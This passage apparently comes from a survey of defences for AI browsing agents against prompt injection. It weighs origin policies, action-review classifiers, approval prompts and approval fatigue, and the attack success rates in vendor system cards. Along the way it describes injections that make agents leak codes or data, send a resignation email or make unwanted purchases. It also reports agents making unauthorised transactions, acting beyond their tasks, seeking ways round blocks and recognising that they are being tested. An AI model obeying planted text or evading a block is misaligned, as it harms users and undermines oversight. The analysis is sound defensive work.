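The discount example is a weaker objection to SOPGuard than it seems. Wang and colleagues agree that a transfer the user wants is legitimate, so they chose to ask about transfers instead of blocking them. But the origins alone don't show whether the user's request already covers a transfer, so SOPGuard has to ask about harmless ones too.

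The profile attack is harder to prevent, because a rule about origins cannot detect a leak within a single origin. SPIDES also identifies permitted readers by origin, so it cannot distinguish a private page from a public one on the same site. In the profile attack, P_F allowed the agent to type the email address into the public profile, and SPIDES stopped the attack only when the agent tried to click "Save changes". The researchers assume that sites do nothing important with text until someone submits it. A shared document that saves as the agent types would violate that assumption and could leak the data before any click.

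The same-origin policy is a useful minimum, but it is too narrow to be the only goal. In Brave's demonstration, Comet took a login code from Gmail and posted it on Reddit, and a rule that tracks data between origins should have caught this. SOPGuard can apply such a rule without either site's cooperation, so browser makers could adopt it now. Preventing a hostile review from causing the wrong purchase requires finer labels, which someone who knows the page has to supply.

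### How far the finer limits depend on correct labels

SPIDES treats any unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public, so operators need to label only the exceptions. But if the shop forgets to label its reviews, the agent will read them as though the shop had written them, and an injection in one can trigger a purchase without approval. Automatic labelling would carry the same risk. The model Nikolić and colleagues tried missed some untrusted element types on Booking.com and GitLab, and SPIDES would treat those as trusted.

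The user's list of trusted sites can also be wrong. If the user has an account on a site that is missing from the list, SPIDES treats the private data there as public and does not detect that a click may use the account. If the list includes a dishonest site, the site's operator can label an injection as trusted. Zverev and colleagues suggest starting from public databases of reputable sites. They also compare the labels to the accessibility information that many operators already provide, and argue that most operators would find the extra work manageable.

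MicroNet does not test any of these problems. The researchers built the sites and labelled every element correctly, so the 0% shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not how often real operators would get them right or how SPIDES would perform on pages that change constantly. SPIDES also works only with agents that read accessibility snapshots, not those that work from screenshots.

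The other defences rest on the same kind of evidence. Meng and colleagues wrote the GitLab sitemap for their own test, and Parker gives no attack success rate for Agent Origin Sets. The choice of test can greatly affect the results. Wang and colleagues tested SOPGuard on a benchmark they had designed themselves, and it let through no attacks. It let through more than half on a benchmark built by another team, largely because that team counted more kinds of harm.

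## Checking actions and asking the user before they take effect

Even with tight limits on sites and data, an agent may have permission to do something harmful, such as ordering the wrong earphones from a permitted shop. Developers can catch the action before it takes effect. In current products, it may have to pass a site permission check, a review by a second model, a check against a list of sensitive sites and a sign-in step, and finally get the user's approval.

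The products have changed since Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested them. In July, Stan's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August. MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) reported that some Atlas features would move to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI also offers a cloud browser, which runs on a remote machine.

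### Permission to use a site

Most products let users decide which sites the agent may use. Perplexity gives Comet users three settings for each site: full control, reading only, or no access. These override the general setting, so the assistant can remain active on a site where a user once gave it control, even after they switch it off in the general setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users can allow a single action on a site or always allow actions there. Companies can also restrict Claude to a list of approved sites.

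Site permissions can't stop an attack placed on a permitted site, such as a malicious review on a trusted shop's website. But the attacker gains less if the agent isn't logged in there. Atlas had a logged-out mode for its agent. OpenAI explained that in this mode the agent ignored the browser's existing cookies and started without access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommended this mode for any task that didn't need an account.

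According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser has its own cookies and doesn't use the tabs, saved passwords or sign-ins in the user's own browser. But it keeps any session the user opens in it, so an account needed for one task can remain accessible during later ones. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* is for tasks that need the user's existing logins to sites such as Gmail. Claude also works in the user's own browser, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile with no access to bank, health or government accounts.

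### A second model that reviews each action

Chrome checks the agent's proposed actions with a second model called the User Alignment Critic. Parker explains that the planning model, which has read the page, proposes an action, and the Critic approves the action only if it serves the user's goal. The Critic receives metadata about the action but no raw page content. If the Critic rejects the action, it sends the planner feedback so the planner can try again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

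An injection on the page therefore can't reach the Critic directly. But the Critic also has less information for judging an action. It could easily reject an order for a laptop when the user asked for earphones, but an order for the wrong earphones might seem to match the request. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks the Critic stops or how many legitimate actions it blocks.

Anthropic's equivalent is Auto Mode, which it first built for its coding agent, Claude Code. Under the name "Automatically approve", it is now the default in the newer of Claude in Chrome's two side panels. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. The first scans web pages and other incoming text for injections and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The second is a classifier that decides whether a potentially risky action may run, based on the user's messages and the agent's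 actions. Anthropic withholds the text the agent has read, because any injection would be there, and the agent's explanations, because they might lead the classifier to approve a dangerous action.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%.

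That leniency also let through more of the dangerous actions. The two stages together missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. When the classifier does block an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task. Claude Code asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

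Anthropic says the automated check in the browser also receives the latest screenshot. This should help it predict what a click will do, but the screenshot may contain the attacker's text, so the browser version loses part of the isolation that protects the coding version. The error rates come from coding work and may not hold for clicks on web pages.

OpenAI describes a similar check for site tools, which are functions that a website offers to ChatGPT. Before each call, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive.

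### Sensitive sites, passwords and payments

Chrome asks the user before the agent opens any site on a fixed list, which covers areas such as banking and medical information. This check is deterministic, but it doesn't apply to a bank missing from the list. Claude asks before opening financial sites and blocks adult and piracy sites. Anthropic admits that its lists are probably incomplete.

Several products also keep passwords away from the model. Google Password Manager can sign the agent in with the user's permission, and 1Password can do the same for Claude. OpenAI's cloud browser pauses and shows the user a form whose contents go straight to the browser. Notebookcheck reports that, before the form appears, a separate model checks the page for signs of phishing and the user can inspect the address.

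These designs protect the password but not the account, because a planted instruction can misuse the account once the agent is logged in. The separation also fails if the agent can operate the password manager, as Comet could in Zenity's attack.

The final check is asking the user to confirm an action, which Google has described with varying confidence. Berschadski wrote in August 2026 that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker had earlier written only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* is just as cautious, listing buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make.

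According to Parker, Chrome uses both deterministic and model-based checks to decide when to ask the user. Some confirmations therefore depend on a model recognising that a click is a purchase, even if the pause itself is deterministic.

In its guide, Anthropic bars Claude from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files, and requires explicit permission before Claude enters potentially sensitive information, whatever mode the user has chosen. But the guide also describes a "Skip all approvals" mode in which Claude never pauses to ask and nothing checks its actions. These statements are hard to reconcile, so anyone relying on the permission requirement should test it in that mode.

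The table compares the main settings. It relies on the vendors' documentation, on MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* for OpenAI's site setting, and on The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* for Comet's confirmations.

| Product | Sites | Signing in | Payments, messages and deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
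| Chrome auto browse | Gemini chooses them after the user approves a plan | Password manager, with the user's permission | Aims to ask before messages and data changes; may hand payments to the user |
| Claude in Chrome | The user allows one action or all actions on a site | 1Password can fill in the login | Bars purchases and permanent deletions; Auto Mode screens other actions |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Asks before using a site, by default | The user fills in a form the model cannot see | OpenAI advises users to review sensitive steps |
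| Comet | Full control, reading only or no access | Asks first | Asks before purchases |

### How well people judge approval requests

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, when the company published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention.

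In an experiment in the August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published the result while making Auto Mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. But independent studies of other tasks have also found that people approve many harmful requests.

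In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. Those who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task.

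The proportion of harmful requests probably explains some of the difference between the studies. Half the requests were harmful in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of 18 in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The proportion in real browsing is closer to that in Anthropic's test, so people may do worse in practice than the two academic studies suggest.

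Browser makers have faced the same problem. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a site's security certificate, according to a 2013 study, *Alice in Warningland*, cited by the software blog tianpan.co (2026). Hossain and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that how well a warning works depends strongly on its design.

People who tire of prompts may also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A product that treats a run of approvals as a sign of trust, and stops asking, could therefore be responding to fatigue instead.

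### What a day of approvals would look like

Google lets AI Pro subscribers start 20 tasks a day. Zverev and colleagues measured an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task for SPIDES and 0.22 for SOPGuard. At those rates, 20 completed tasks would require about 37 approvals with SPIDES and about four with SOPGuard. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds to answer a conventional prompt, so answering 37 would take about ten minutes.

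In Anthropic's experiment, people missed almost every dangerous command after 50 prompts. A SPIDES user would pass 50 prompts on the second day, and a SOPGuard user on the twelfth. The comparison is rough, because the testers saw all their prompts in one session and a night's break may restore some attention. None of these studies followed people for weeks. But nearly all prompts in ordinary use would be harmless. If an attack triggered one prompt a month, the SPIDES user would have to pick it out from about 1,100.

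SPIDES's 0% attack success rate assumes that the user never makes this mistake. Suppose that a share r of attacks leads to an approval prompt, users approve a share q of those prompts, and one approval is enough for the attack to succeed. If SPIDES stops all the other attacks, the success rate is r × q. If half of all attacks led to a prompt, the success rate would be about 28% with the 55.0% approval rate from Hossain and colleagues' study, and 43% with the 86.4% from Anthropic's.

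The value r = 1/2 is only an illustration. The true value could be much lower, since SPIDES hides planted instructions from the acting model until the agent asks to see them. The calculation still shows that the guarantee depends on a person whenever SPIDES asks for approval.

SOPGuard prompts the user only about transfers between origins, so its smaller number of prompts does not make it safer. A product's prompt count therefore means little without a list of the harmful actions that would trigger a prompt.

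### Safeguard or transfer of blame

In its help page for auto browse, Google tells users that monitoring tasks is the most important way to protect against risk. There is a good case for this view, because the user knows better than any model what they wanted, and a pause enforced by software lets them object even after an injection has fooled the agent. Yan's participants blocked most of the unwanted actions when they had to approve each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

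Critics think the human check has largely stopped working. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that many approvals are not meaningful reviews, citing Anthropic's 93% figure. The blogger Changkun quotes research that makes a stronger claim, that an agent needing only a simple approval to act poses risks similar to those of a fully autonomous one.

The vendors' rules on responsibility strengthen the complaint. Google tells users they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. Anthropic also holds users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf.

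A confirmation is most useful when it is rare and concerns something the user can judge, such as a price or a recipient. A vendor that shows users dozens of vague confirmations a day and then blames them for what they approved does little to reduce the risk.

### Asking less often and more clearly

An agent can ask for approval less often by asking about a whole plan instead of each action. Chrome does this before each task, as does Claude in Chrome's older side panel. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, though some rejections may reflect a preference for another approach. But users approve a plan before the agent has read the pages it will visit, so the plan can't reveal an injection on one of those pages.

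Another approach is to screen actions automatically and ask only about risky ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as the only approach that promises both few approval requests and high security, but found no product using it. Auto Mode comes close. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar system that the self-driving company Nuro built before Auto Mode was available. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. Willison agrees that Auto Mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

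Letting users set rules in advance worked less well in Yan's study. Some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which left most decisions for later. They blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people asked to approve every action. When prompted about overreach, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for that group and 46% for a third group prompted by an automated reviewer. Setting the rules may have given them a false sense of security, but the study cannot establish the cause.

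Clearer approval prompts can help people make better decisions. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. A conventional prompt shows a permitted recipient and an ordinary file name, so nothing looks wrong.

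An alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction word for word next to the exact action the agent is about to take. It explains in a sentence or two that the file came from the full invoice data and would go to the auditor, and it links to the recorded steps. This information comes from software that tracks files, so a misled agent can't rewrite it.

People using the ledger approved 24.2% of harmful requests, less than half the rate with the conventional prompt. Most of the improvement came from the extra information rather than its arrangement. With a plain log of the same facts in time order, the rate was 32.5%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The ledger also depends on the software detecting the problem. In a separate test, the software did so in 89.2% of the harmful cases.

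The median decision took 33 seconds with the clearer ledger prompt, about twice as long as with the conventional one. At that speed, the 37 daily prompts in the SPIDES example would take about 20 minutes, and few users are likely to keep spending that long. Clearer prompts are therefore practical only if users see fewer of them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings for those that are hard to reverse. It also raises the problem that an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing. When Auto Mode blocks an action, it tells Claude not to try to get round the block. But this is only an instruction, which the model may not follow, so the checks still have to catch any further attempt.

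## Testing a defence before and after release

Anyone who secures a browsing agent has to test whether these measures work together. Most of the public evidence comes from system cards, which are AI companies' reports on the abilities and risks of new models. The attack success rates in them range from zero to more than half, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the companies tested.

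### What a sound test fixes

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much depends on the test set-up. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resists 96.23% of indirect injections in the company's standard test, so about 3.8% succeed. In another test, the model has a browsing task and no internet connection, but it can reach a simulated message board where planted messages urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions 52% of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, and it reports the result under alignment, not prompt injection, although in both tests the model reads instructions that its user did not write.

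A test report therefore has to state what the attacker knows and can do. MicroNet, for example, lets the attacker dictate the output of any model that reads planted text, while SOPBench requires the attacker to persuade the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls its assumptions deliberately permissive, because attackers may refine their text on the same scenarios used in the test and get many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. These arguments are less reassuring for a browser that anyone can install and attack in private, as Zenity did.

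An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but within 200 attempts the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. An attacker can also make many attempts at once by planting text where many agents will read it. If a comment reached 100,000 agents and worked on 0.2% of them, it would hijack about 200.

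Results also depend on the agent's tools. When Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Against Claude Mythos 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7% in its browser test. Different attackers ran those two tests, so the tools may not explain the whole gap, but a coding test can't substitute for a browser test. The model's settings matter too. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 reason at length before acting lowered the attack success rate from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

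The report also has to list the safeguards that were on and state whether its success rate counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. These can move in opposite directions. In coding tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic added probes that inspect incoming text for injections. The share of attempts that succeeded fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Chance may explain the rise, but a company that published only one of these measures could make the same safeguard look helpful or harmful, depending on which it chose.

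Finally, testers need to know how often the agent causes harm without an attacker. Otherwise, they might blame an injection for a purchase the agent would have made anyway. OpenAI tests agents on workplace tasks made difficult by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0%, which fell to 7.4% when the model received a written policy on when to ask the user. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it.

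### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run and gives every model the same test, but it becomes less informative as models improve. The attacks in WASP, for example, stopped working against recent models and worked again only after Nikolić and colleagues strengthened them. Anthropic dropped Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Anthropic's models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason.

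People can supply newer attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models and breached every model at least once.

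That is roughly 19,000 attempts per model. If the attempts were independent and evenly spread, a model with a 99.98% chance of resisting each one would still have about a 98% chance of failing at least once. The competition therefore shows that none of the 13 models was immune, but knowing that each was breached at least once does not distinguish the strong models from the weak ones.

Gray Swan later turned this kind of contest into a benchmark, again with the two institutes and several AI companies. Anthropic says participants looked for attacks in 28 new scenarios, in which a planted instruction is meant to cause irreversible harm such as stealing data or moving money. Anthropic's test used 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked across several models. This makes the set useful for comparing models, but it leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness in only one model, which a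 real attacker could still use.

Adaptive attackers fill that gap to varying degrees. For coding and computer use, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers, and gives it 200 attempts per scenario. In the computer-use test, Shade optimises its attacks directly on the test cases. In the coding test, it was trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, and was then used against the new ones. The coding result therefore shows how well older weaknesses carry over to a new model, and could miss weaknesses that the older models didn't have. Both tests appear under the heading of adaptive attackers, so a reader has to check which models and scenarios the attacker was trained on.

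### Anthropic's results in the browser

Anthropic's browser test uses 129 simulated environments that the company keeps out of training. Professional testers wrote the attacks, Anthropic made sure the agent always saw them, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. The attacker had ten attempts per environment. The table gives results for models using extended thinking.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, Auto Mode | Scenarios breached, Auto Mode |
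|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 is a large improvement on Opus 4.8, but its zero attack success rate depends on Auto Mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that reviews the agent's actions. No attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 with safeguards either, although nearly a third did without them. In this test, turning on Auto Mode made more difference than choosing a better model. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 was nearly immune to injections in Anthropic's own software, which is a fair description only when Auto Mode is on.

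Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which uses the probes even with Auto Mode off, so the product never runs in the "no safeguards" condition. The risk to a user with Auto Mode off presumably lies between the two pairs of columns, but Anthropic gives no browser figure for it. Anthropic also gives no task completion rate beside these results, so they don't show how much legitimate work Auto Mode blocked.

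The choice of unit also changes the comparison between models. Opus 5 is about four times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 when counted by attempts, but only slightly worse when counted by scenarios, with 11 breached compared with 9. The attempt count is the better measure of risk from an attacker who gets one try, and the scenario count is better for an attacker who can rehearse.

### What no successes in 129 scenarios can prove

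A test with no successful attacks still leaves room for a real risk. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of a successful attack, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

An agent that failed in 1 of every 43 scenarios would have a 5% chance of passing Anthropic's test without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure.

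Calculating the limit from all 1,290 attempts instead of the 129 scenarios would misleadingly lower it to about 0.23%. The ten attempts in each scenario share the same page, task and attacker's goal, so an agent that resists the first will probably resist the others. They therefore add much less evidence than ten separate scenarios would.

Even the 2.3% limit assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that users will meet. Anthropic chose them, so the true rate in use could be far below 2.3% or above it, and no calculation from these 129 cases can determine which. The test may be harder than real life because ordinary users will meet few attacks written by professionals, and their agents will scroll past some of those. But it may also lack whole kinds of attack that nobody at Anthropic thought of.

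Anthropic does not state whether the testers revised their attack text against Auto Mode itself or only against the model. If they revised it only against the model, the zero shows that Auto Mode stops attacks designed without it in mind, but does not show that it would withstand the kind of adaptive attack used in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### Why attempts do not add up neatly

On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If 15 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

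1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%.

Gray Swan's benchmark measured a rate of 2.0% over 15 attempts, lower than the single-attempt rate of 0.2% would imply if the attempts were independent. Rounding cannot explain the whole difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would imply 2.2%. The gap is much wider for weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% would imply about 38% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

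The reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario i, and let p̄ be the average of these chances. The share of scenarios breached within k attempts is then the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. For k > 1, this is less than 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ unless every scenario is equally vulnerable, because repeated successes in a weak scenario count only once.

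In Anthropic's browser test, successful attacks were also concentrated in a few scenarios. Attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios and breached only 11. Their success rate was 3.70% per attempt overall, but more than 40% within those 11. If every attempt had independently had a 3.70% chance of success, they would have breached about 41 scenarios. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, all the successful attacks came in the same one of 14 scenarios.

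A developer can look for whatever the weak scenarios have in common and fix it, while an attacker who finds one of them can probably use the same trick again. The average describes neither situation well. Calculations that assume that attempts are independent, such as the earlier estimate of 76% for Claude Opus 4.5 over 100 attempts, give an upper limit on the share of scenarios breached.

### Why the companies' numbers cannot be ranked

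OpenAI reports a large improvement for GPT-6 Astra, but the gain does not extend to the whole GPT-6 family. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives indirect-attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra's resistance at 99.79%, meaning 0.21% of attacks succeed. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol, equivalent to an attack success rate of 2.87%. A product that sends some requests to GPT-6 Sol, the less capable model, could therefore be much more vulnerable than Astra's figure suggests.

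Astra's 0.21% is not comparable with Opus 5's 3.70% in the browser, because the two tests have almost nothing in common. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, and its attacks arrive through emails, files, code repositories and other tools as well as web pages. Anthropic's attacks come from professional testers and arrive only in a browser. OpenAI averages over individual queries to the model, while Anthropic counts attempts and scenarios.

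OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, also helps to train the models it tests, so a model may have learned to resist GPT-Red's particular attacks rather than injections in general. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI guards against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. OpenAI mentions no such precaution for the injection test.

The results for GPT-5.6 suggest that the choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of model. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which Anthropic ran on its own and its competitors' models, the three models rank in the opposite order.

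| Model | Success rate in OpenAI's indirect-attack test | Success within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

If two tests rank three models from one company in different orders, comparing one firm's private test results with another's is unlikely to produce a reliable ranking of the companies.

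Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest to a common test, but its name refers to more than one set of attacks. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round, and reported 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol over 15 attempts, compared with Anthropic's 20.0% on the smaller set. OpenAI's 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because the attacks differed and Astra was tested with safeguards on, while Opus 5 was tested without them.

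Comparisons within Anthropic's own run are more reliable, because every model faced the same 1,130 attacks. The most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, more than eight times the rate for Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included some, so any bias from this difference would have favoured the competitors. However, Anthropic reported the test in a document promoting its own model's safety. It also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable, because participants developed the attacks against a set of models that included it. With those reservations, the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since replaced, is probably real for attacks of this kind in July 2026.

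Even results from one company's cards may not be directly comparable. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of an earlier Anthropic card, reports that attacks on Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards succeeded in one of 148 browser environments. Attacks on its successor, Mythos 5, succeeded in 71 of 129. The newer model may be more vulnerable, but Anthropic had also changed the environments, so the two results don't measure the difference between the models.

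### What the figures mean for newer models

Most of these rates are for models released between July and September 2026, and both companies have since released newer ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

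These models may not inherit their predecessors' resistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted how both GPT-6.2 models handle high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. This shows that robustness can fall from one version to the next, even at a company that trains for it. It does not prove that GPT-6.2 is easier to hijack, because a jailbreak comes from the user and an injection comes from a third party. Both this decline and Mythos 5's weak result in the browser are reasons to test again after every change of model.

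OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested, which could make laboratory results look too good. A model that notices a shop is artificial may treat a suspicious review there as part of the test, then miss the same trick on a real site. Testers can reduce this problem by using realistic pages, but a released product will always encounter pages they did not anticipate.

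### Testing after release

Vendors keep attacking their own products. In its December 2025 article on hardening Atlas, OpenAI described an attacker built from a language model and trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker proposed an injection, tried it on a simulated copy of the browsing agent, and received a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which it could use to revise the injection and try again. OpenAI argued that access to the agent's full reasoning gave it an advantage over outsiders, who can't see that reasoning.

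In one attack OpenAI discovered, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against the attacks it had discovered, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released both as an update to Atlas. It intends to repeat this cycle of finding a new kind of attack, training against it and releasing the result. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded at the time that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

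Atlas has closed, but the method continues in GPT-Red. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and rewarded it for finding successful attacks. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-6 Astra to resist injections while still completing legitimate tasks. An attacker that improves along with the model is less likely to become outdated than a fixed set of attacks. However, it looks only for the kinds of attack its training has led it to, which is a reason to use human testers and rival tools as well.

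Google tests Chrome in a similar way. Parker describes a system that generates malicious websites in a sealed environment and tests Gemini on them. Security researchers write the first attacks, and language models produce variations. Google prioritises text that could reach many people, such as social media posts and advertisements, and attacks with lasting consequences, such as payments and stolen passwords. Engineers see the attack success rate after each change and can catch any that weakens the defences before it reaches users. Chrome's automatic updates deliver repairs quickly. Parker gives no success rates, so outsiders can't judge the results.

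Rerunning known attacks can show that an earlier repair has stopped working, although a fixed set of attacks is little help in predicting what a new attacker might do. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing before it releases a model, and a browser developer could do the same with known injections. A developer who repairs a flaw should also test variations of the original attack, since a small variation defeated Perplexity's first repair for Zenity's attack on local files.

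Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, bring in people who don't share the vendor's assumptions. Google offers up to $20,000 for a serious flaw that breaches the security boundaries of Chrome's agent. These reports can reveal attacks that no internal test covered, but they can't be used to calculate an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many people tried and failed. A bounty also protects users only if the vendor acts on the reports, and several of those from LayerX and Manifold Security led to no lasting fix.

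Anthropic has used a live bounty in a more measurable way. It invited participants to attack its latest model directly and published the results in its system cards. The company was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card in July, so the model reached users before the test began.

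## Technical standards for how websites and agents deal with each other

Developers can train a model, scan pages, limit which origins an agent can access and have it ask for confirmation without any help from the sites it visits. But most of the defences that held up best once an attacker had fooled the model depend on information that only a site's operator reliably knows, such as which text a stranger wrote and which request deletes an account. So far researchers have mostly supplied this information themselves, for a handful of sites.

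| What the site would supply | Defences that use it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on untrusted or confidential parts of a page | Masking, SPIDES | The agent reads a stranger's text as if the operator had written it |
| A description of what each web request does | ceLLMate, COBRA | The browser cannot tell a harmful request to a permitted site from a harmless one |
| A set of documented functions | Baya | The planner has to look at the page before choosing an action |

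A shared protocol would let operators publish this information once, in a form every agent could read.

### Labels for untrusted and confidential content

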